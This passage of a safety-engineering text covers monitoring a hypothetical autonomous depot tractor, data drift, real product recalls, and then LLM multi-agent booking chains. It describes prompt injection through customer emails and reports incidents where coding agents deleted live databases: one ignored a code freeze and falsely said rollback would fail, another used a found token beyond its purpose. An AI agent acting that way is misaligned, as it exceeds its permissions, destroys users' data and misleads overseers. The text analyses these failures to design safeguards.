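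The thresholds and actions in this table are hypothetical, like the tractor. They are based on an assumed fleet of 100 tractors that works 75,000 hours a quarter.

| Indicator | Claim it checks | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People entering the path | Exposure | More than 90 in a quarter (the claim allows 75) | Drive at walking pace in the affected area and find out how people get in |
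| Test figure at the gate, which every tractor must detect at the start of a shift | Detection | One miss | Park that tractor |
| Staged encounters with a dummy, 100 a month across the fleet | Detection | Four detector misses (the claim allows one) | Drive the whole fleet at walking pace until engineers find the cause |
| Stops for a person whom only the scanner detected | Detection | Three in a quarter (the claim allows 0.75) | Review every recording and stage more encounters of that kind |
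| People on fixed-camera video whom neither channel detected | Independence | One | Park the fleet |
| Distance left after stopping for a person | Braking | Less than one metre | Treat it as a near miss, and park the tractor until an engineer has reviewed it |
| Messages more than 100 milliseconds old on arrival | Containment | More than one in 10,000 during a shift | Park the tractor after its trip and check the processor |
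| Messages in an unknown format or version | Correct use | One | Stop, and restore the last pair of versions tested together |
| Fog at the weather station while the tractors drive normally | Conditions | One hour | Let the weather station park the fleet until engineers have corrected the fog monitor |

Some of these counts vary by chance, so the engineers choose thresholds that rarely cause a false alarm but quickly reveal a large change. If the detector misses one dummy in 100, there is about a 2% chance of at least four misses in a month. If it misses one in ten, that chance rises to 99%. People who enter the path unprompted provide much weaker evidence, because the fleet meets only about 300 of them a year. A depot with ten tractors would have a scanner-only stop about once every three years, so the supplier should combine the records of all its customers.

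The depot's fixed cameras, like the cameras on Austin's buses, can show what the machine missed. Someone at the depot has to watch a sample of the video, but can do it the next day.

A machine can detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An indicator that only compared detections with actual floods would have missed this fault. For the same reason, the tractor's near-miss indicator measures where the tractor stopped, not whether the detector reported a person.

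False alarms also need a limit, even when the system responds by stopping. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) describes a recall of Tandem insulin pumps that falsely detected a blockage and suspended insulin until the user responded. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The news report doesn't mention machine learning, but a learned detector could trigger the same kind of stop. A sudden drop in the tractor's false stops is also worth investigating, because the detector may have become less sensitive to people.

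### When the yard changes but the detector does not

A frozen detector can become less accurate because its inputs change. Suppose it misses 0.5% of people in ordinary clothing and 10% of people in dark coats. In summer, one person in 20 wears a dark coat, and the detector misses:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 1%

In winter, one in four does, and the detector misses:

0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 10% ≈ 2.9%

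The detector and the correct answer for each image are the same as before. If the shared failures stay constant, the joint failure rate of the detector and scanner rises from 6 to about 7.7 in 100,000, and this increase uses up most of the reserve in the tractor's risk budget. Engineers can find this kind of drift without labelling images by comparing how dark the clothing is in recent images and in the test set.

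The correct output can also change while the images stay the same (concept drift). Longer trailers cut across more ground on corners, so if the depot buys them, a person standing where it was safe last year may now be in the path. An input monitor will not flag the images, because they resemble many earlier ones. The engineers need new labels based on the new path, or an agreement to hold a review whenever the trailers change.

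People's behaviour may also drift. Once staff learn that the tractor always stops, they may walk in front of it more often. The exposure claim then becomes false, even though the detector performs as well as before.

### Glucose sensors that read too low

A fault in a sensor can cause concept drift for the system that uses its readings. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors after finding in internal tests that some could give falsely low readings. It traced the problem to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. Abbott estimated that people had already used about half of these or let them expire.

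At the time of the announcement, Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of severe adverse events potentially associated with the fault, including 57 in the United States. It had also received reports of seven deaths, all outside the United States. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. People may have reported earlier events after hearing about the correction, so the increase doesn't show that harm continued at the same rate.

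It is unclear whether any of these cases involved automated dosing. The FDA describes harm through patients' own treatment decisions, such as eating too many carbohydrates or skipping insulin. But its notice also includes instructions for people who use the sensor with a connected insulin delivery device, so the correction covered them too.

The simple dosing rule used earlier aims for 110 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. If an automated system applies this rule when the true level is 210 but the sensor reads 110, the patient needs two units and gets none. The same happens at the next reading, while the controller's log shows almost perfect glucose levels.

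Abbott advised users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever the readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations. This makes the patient the independent channel, which doesn't work while the patient is asleep. A dosing system could instead check for an unexplained fall in the patient's daily insulin and prompt the patient to do a blood test in the morning. The accuracy study a sensor must pass before sale can't replace such an indicator, because a production line can develop a fault years later.

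### Retraining on what the tractor caused

Careless retraining on recent images from the yard to correct for drift can make the detector worse, because the tractor's own actions determine which images exist and what they seem to show.

A detector that labels its own training images passes its misses on to the next version, as in the example of the dark coat. If it also labels the test images, the test hides those misses. Suppose the test images contain 20 crouching people and the old detector finds 10. Measured against its own labels, it makes no mistakes, while a better detector that finds all 20 appears to raise 10 false alarms.

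Using outcomes as labels causes a different error. When the detector finds somebody and the tractor stops in time, there is no collision. If a program labels every stop without a collision as a false alarm, it mislabels these correct detections, and a new version trained on those labels learns not to brake.

Selective recording is harder to notice. If the tractor saves images only when it brakes, the training set will never include anyone it drove past. If it always slows down near the workshop, all its images from there will be sharp, and a detector trained on them may fail when the depot raises the speed limit.

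A random sample of images would avoid the selection bias but contain almost no people, because the camera takes 36 million images between encounters. The engineers can get useful examples from scanner-only stops, fixed cameras and staged encounters, labeled by people who can't see what the detector reported. They should store the software version, the speed and the state of the brakes with each image. They also need a separate test set, collected with an attendant driving and never used for training.

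### The update that made cars pass school buses

Waymo's school-bus fault began when an update to one part of its software changed how another part behaved. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

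Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. Its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then carried on. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. By then NHTSA had opened an investigation, on 17 October, after the Atlanta incident. It judged that earlier cases were highly likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

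On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. In December, it formally recalled the earlier software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

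The violations continued after Waymo gave assurances, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, so a notice about a fix should state how much of the fleet has it.

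That can't explain the later cases. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

At least one of the later violations happened differently, after a human remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Because the car had stopped correctly before it received that answer, a fix to the prediction software alone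 could not have prevented this violation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Dangerous passing therefore recurred, but investigators have not established how often the original fault caused it. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo points to significant improvements and no citations since March. This is encouraging, although those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

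Waymo also argued that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that its chief safety officer cited thousands of bus encounters a week and the lack of a collision in the events in question. Human drivers do break this rule often, and Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But we can't tell much from that total without knowing how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each met a stopped bus. Even if the comparison favoured Waymo, the narrower claim that the car stays put until the bus retracts its stop arm would still be false.

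Waymo declined the district's request to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running. But in 2026, when its software could let cars enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving first, began updating the cars on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). The depot should also restrict operation before updating the software. If a fault occurs only in certain places or at certain times, avoiding them protects people while engineers look for the cause.

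### Updating either end of the chain

An update to the detector can make the brake controller's rules wrong, and an update to the controller can make the detector's error limits wrong. The engineers can use one procedure for both kinds of update.

1. Compare the new version with the interface contract, which sets out what each message means and what the two sides assume about each other. A detector that starts to report "cyclist" as well as "person" breaks the contract if the controller brakes only for "person".
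2. List the claims that the change could affect. A new detector affects detection and independence, and also containment if it takes longer to process an image.
3. Retest the chain. Engineers can run the new detector on recordings from earlier encounters, but only up to the moment when it would have braked and the old one didn't, or the reverse. After that, the recording shows a drive that would not have happened. The engineers need new encounters with the tractor driving itself for the rest.
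4. Release the update in stages: in shadow operation, on one tractor at walking pace, at one depot, and then everywhere. Each stage should last for a set number of relevant encounters, not a set number of days. On one tractor, 300 staged encounters without a detector miss would take ten days at 30 a day.
5. Keep a way back. The old detector has to work with the controller that is now installed, so engineers must test that pair before they need it. If both ends are changing, they can first install a controller that accepts both message formats, then the new detector.

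Staged deployment reveals a fault only if the early stages include the situation that triggers it. A month of driving in the school holidays would provide little evidence of how a car behaves around school buses.

Higher average accuracy is a poor reason to skip any of these steps. Suppose the current detector misses one frame in ten, with independent errors, so it almost never misses all five frames of the shortest encounter. A new version combines several images to give steadier results and misses only 4% of frames, but half of its misses come from the 2% of people it fails to find in any frame. It therefore misses one encounter in 50, when the tractor's safety argument allows one in 100. The steadier results don't help the controller, because it needs only one detection per encounter.

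Upgrading the detector can also make the scanner a less effective backup. In 100,000 encounters, a detector that just meets its limit misses 1,000 people, and the scanner also misses six of them. Suppose a new version misses only 500 because it is much better in daylight, but it is slightly worse in fog, where the scanner also performs poorly. If the scanner also misses 12 of those 500, the tractor hits 12 people instead of six, even though the detector is better overall.

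### Getting planned updates approved in advance

When a product needs official approval, a new application for every retrained model can delay improvements. In 2022, the US Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and submits it with its application for the device. Under the FDA's guidance for devices with AI software, which the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

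- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of each change's benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change that isn't in the plan is subject to the usual rules and may need a new application.

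The tractor's supplier could write a similar plan with the depot, even though no US medical rule applies to the tractor. The plan might allow retraining on new work clothes, as long as the camera, message format and processing time stay the same. The new version would have to miss no more than one person in 100, both overall and among crouching people, and the scanner would have to catch as large a share of those misses as before. A change to the camera would need a full review.

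Such a plan controls only deliberate changes, so it would not have prevented the fault on Abbott's production line. It also covers only one manufacturer's product. If the sensor, dosing software and pump come from three companies, an authorised change to the sensor can still violate an assumption in the dosing software, unless the protocol requires tests with the connected products. The choice of tests matters as much within one company. Waymo's August release might have passed a test that required only more accurate predictions of other road users' behaviour, because the fault appeared when a car had already stopped for a school bus and had to decide whether to stay there.

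## Apply the method to language models and software agents

The depot's tractors take their jobs from a booking database. Customers email the depot to book, move or cancel trailers, and a clerk reads each email and updates the database. Suppose the depot replaces the clerk with several software agents. In each agent, a language model reads text, chooses the next step and carries it out through tools such as a database connection. Each model's output becomes the next model's input, and the last model changes the booking. If the agents record a tank of solvent as ordinary freight, a tractor may park it beside the battery chargers before anyone reads the entry.

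Much of the method still applies. The engineers list what the clerk did, including unwritten habits such as phoning a customer whose request looked odd. They work backwards from the harm to the errors that would cause it, agree on what each message means, and put limits on the part they can't prove. Testing changes the most, because a failure rate is much harder to establish.

### Why the failure rate is hard to establish

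The tractor's detector has three possible results, so engineers could trace the effects of each kind of error. A language model can produce any text, so nobody can list every wrong output. Engineers can more easily list what the receiving system can do with the text. The booking database, for example, might accept a dozen kinds of change, and the engineers can rate each by what would happen if it were wrong.

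Text that the model should only read can also contain instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. An email might include a line asking for the release of another customer's trailer, and the model may act on it as if the depot had written it. How often this happens depends on who writes to the depot, so engineers can learn little about it from a test on last year's emails. *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on a monitoring framework, links injected instructions to symptoms such as drifting off the task or ignoring another agent's input. Ordinary errors look the same in a log, so engineers may not recognise an attack.

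A model's behaviour can also change with the wording of its instructions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, that anyone who rewords a prompt or adds a tool "is effectively testing a different agent". The count of error-free tests then starts again, as it does for a retrained detector. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the results change. The depot also needs a contract that fixes the model version, because the model's supplier could otherwise change it between the test and the first working day.

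Finally, there is no agreed list of encounters for software agents. Engineers can count and stage occasions when a person enters the tractor's path, but emails differ in ways that nobody has classified, and one may need two steps where another needs twenty. Many published studies don't help, because they start from failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, analyses only runs that ended in a wrong result, so it can show how agents fail but not how often.

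Reid and colleagues propose multiplying failure rates from simulation by a safety factor. If 2 of 1,000 simulated emails go wrong and the engineers choose a factor of five, they plan for a failure rate of 1%. The factor should be larger when the simulation is complex and nobody has compared it thoroughly with real operation. If no simulated email goes wrong, the product is zero, which is too optimistic. The engineers should then multiply the statistical upper bound of 3 in 1,000 instead, which gives 1.5%. The choice of factor remains a judgement, so the safety case has to state who chose it and why.

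### Ten steps at 99% each

Suppose an email takes ten steps, from identifying the customer to sending a confirmation, and each step goes right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that all ten go right is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

About 96 of every 1,000 emails end in a mistake, although each step looks reliable on its own.

The depot could add a check after every step. If the check finds nine in ten errors and the chain then corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. But the check may misread the same emails as the step it examines. If it therefore finds only half the errors, the rate falls only to 0.5%.

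| Arrangement | Errors left per step | Emails handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 90.4% |
| A check finds nine in ten errors | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| The check shares some of the steps' errors and finds half | 0.5% | 95.1% |

Correcting errors therefore raises the result, but by less when the check makes the same errors as the steps. This common-cause failure also weakened the tractor's scanner.

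If all ten steps fail on the same 1% of emails, perhaps those in a language that the model reads badly, then 99% of emails come out right without any check. A calculation that assumes independent errors would underestimate that figure. But a check that uses the same model will probably fail on those emails too, so the remaining 1% of errors is hard to remove.

False alarms add up in the same way. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, it interrupts almost one in ten emails that the chain would have handled correctly. Somebody has to handle the interrupted emails, so the depot may save less of the clerk's time than it expected.

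The 99% per-step figure is also hard to measure, because people don't always agree on which step went wrong. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience read records of failed runs and looked for the earliest step where a repair could help. All three chose the same step in only 74% of cases. The depot can measure how many emails end with the correct result much more reliably than it can measure individual steps.

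### Two models, the same mistake

An obvious precaution is to run the check on a different model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

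On the larger set of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the smaller set, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two models make errors independently.

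For the depot, this matters when code compares two models' outputs and raises an alarm if they differ. The comparison can't reveal an error that both models make in the same way. Suppose each model misreads 10% of difficult emails, the second misreads 30% of those that the first misreads, and their wrong readings match 60% of the time:

10% × 30% × 60% = 1.8% of difficult emails pass with an error

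If errors were independent and the chance of a match were one in three, the result would be about 0.3%. Kim and colleagues' measurements support the 60%. The 30% is an assumption, because they looked only at questions that both models got wrong. The 60% may also be too high for free text, since a model can misread an email in more ways than a multiple-choice question allows. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make agents reliable through redundancy and consensus. The depot would have to measure both percentages with its own emails before relying on such a design.

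Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade another. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions that it got wrong. The overrating was especially strong for models from the same company. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every pair of models against answers known to be correct. For the depot, that means having people label a sample of emails and counting how many of the chain's errors the check finds.

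### When agents check one another's work

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,642 records from seven systems in which several agents share programming, mathematics and general tasks. The systems failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The paper sorts the failures into 14 types. The most common was repeating steps, at 15.7% of failures, followed by actions that did not match the agent's stated reasoning, at 13.2%. Missing, incomplete and incorrect checks together accounted for about 17%.

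Many of the checking agents did only superficial checks, even when instructed to be thorough. One system produced a chess program that compiled and passed review but didn't follow the rules of chess. That system's success rate rose by 15.6% with the same language model when the team added a check against the task's overall goal. The booking chain should likewise have a check that compares the final database entry with the customer's original email, because checking each step only against the previous one can approve ten consistent steps that start from a misreading.

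Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone will not remove these failures. Their experiments support the weaker claim that design makes a difference when the model stays the same. The failure rates are out of date because most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

The study also used OpenAI's o1 to label most of the records and compared its labels with those of human experts. The model's accuracy was 94%, but it found only 77% of the failures that the experts had marked. Accuracy was higher because most of the 14 failure types are absent from any one record, so a model can score well by correctly leaving them unmarked. An inspector like this would let nearly a quarter of failures pass, and the depot could not tell that from the accuracy figure.

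Individual cases in two 2026 papers show why a second opinion needs testing before it counts in a safety calculation. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examines agents that can consult a stronger model. Among failed attempts at software-repair tasks, problems with checking remained common in every arrangement. Agents also often ignored the advice when they did not control the consultations themselves. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain whose later stages settled on a confident probability without verifying that the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, criticism by fellow agents suppressed a correct minority view.

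Reid and colleagues' method starts from six failure modes: errors that spread from agent to agent, misunderstood messages, shared blind spots, agreement with a wrong majority, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and conflicting goals. Engineers look for them first in simulation, then in an isolated copy of the real system, then in a limited pilot, and finally in monitored operation. They can also insert a faulty agent. At the depot, for example, they could have one agent report the wrong bay and count how many later agents accept the error.

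The method includes a warning that people often supervise a pilot trial more closely than the final system, which may hide failures that appear once they leave. The warning also applies to the tractor's attendant. The guide illustrates its advice with invented cases and gives no evidence that following it reduces accidents. It also assumes that one organisation controls every agent. Further problems can arise if a haulier's agent negotiates with the depot's, because some failures occur only between agents with separate owners or private information, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026).

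### A database deleted in nine seconds

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The deletion went through, so the freeze can't have restricted the agent's access. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

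That separation is necessary but not sufficient, as a later accident shows. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a separate test environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to tell the hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds. Rental firms had customers arriving the next morning and no record of their bookings.

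The agent's instructions prohibited destructive version-control commands unless the user requested them, but did not mention storage volumes. Rules in a prompt can have gaps like this, and the model may also break a rule that does apply, so engineers can't treat such rules as a barrier.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses, maintains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed but the company had not made the choice obvious. Both accept that this token allowed far more than its purpose required. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent tried, so a narrow permission was the most important missing safeguard.

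Railway also had no delay for deletion commands sent by programs, although people who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds. The backups appeared to be gone too, and PocketOS first had to restart from a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

Crane published the agent's explanation of its mistake as a confession, but Reid and colleagues caution that an agent's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions. An investigator should therefore rely on the command log and the token's permissions, which were enough to establish what happened without the agent's account.

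Data lost through an agent's mistake can't always be recovered. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents went beyond what people had authorised.

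### Limits to replace the clerk

The booking chain needs barriers that work even when the model is wrong. Ordinary software can provide most of them.

| Safeguard | In the booking chain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output format | The model fills in a trailer number, action, bay and time, and code rejects anything else | Wrong values in the right fields |
| Checks by ordinary code | The trailer exists, it belongs to the sender, and the bay may hold its cargo | A permitted change that the customer didn't want |
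| Narrow permissions | The agent can change only the sender's bookings and can't delete any | Wrong changes to the sender's own bookings |
| Reversible actions | The database keeps the old version of every booking for a week | A trailer that has already left |
| Rate and spending limits | The chain makes at most 20 changes an hour and has a fixed budget per email | Up to 20 wrong changes an hour |
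| Human approval | A clerk approves every release of a load | Approval without a proper look |

**A valid format proves only that the next program can read the message.** The entry "trailer 4127, bay 12, ordinary freight" can be correctly formatted even if the trailer holds solvent. The format also doesn't show that the sender is allowed to change the booking, or that the model followed the depot's instructions rather than a line hidden in the email. *MASLab* (2025) reports that format errors caused 53% of one multi-agent system's failures on a general knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. The remaining 47% and 43% were wrong answers, which perfect formatting would not have fixed.

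Checks by ordinary code can catch more if they use information that the model did not supply. The code should take the type of cargo from the shipper's declaration, because the model's summary will repeat any mistake the model has made. It should also identify the customer from the verified email account. Then, even if the model follows an injected instruction to release somebody else's trailer, the database will reject the request.

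An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake while they can still undo it. If the chain cancels a booking at 6 p.m. on Friday, the office opens 62 hours later, at 8 a.m. on Monday, after a 48-hour undo period has expired. Even a week-long undo period doesn't help if a haulier collects the wrong trailer on Saturday. The engineers therefore have to compare the undo period with the time it takes to detect an error and the time until the action has physical effects.

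Rate limits cap the damage between reviews. If a clerk reviews the changes every two hours, at most 40 wrong ones can accumulate. The limit must count affected records as well as commands, because a single command deleted PocketOS's database. A fixed spending limit stops an agent that gets stuck. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in live systems, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. Engineers still have to decide what happens to an email that the chain has only half processed when an agent reaches its spending limit.

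Human approval works best when the depot keeps it for the few steps that nobody can undo. Studies of automation bias suggest that a clerk who must approve 200 changes a day will soon approve them by habit. If only two of those changes release a load and need approval, the clerk has time to compare each with the original email and phone the customer. Ordinary code should generate the approval screen and show the exact change that the database will make, because a summary written by the model may contain the error the clerk is supposed to catch. The agent must also not be able to give the approval itself, so the clerk's credentials must be stored where the agent can't read them.
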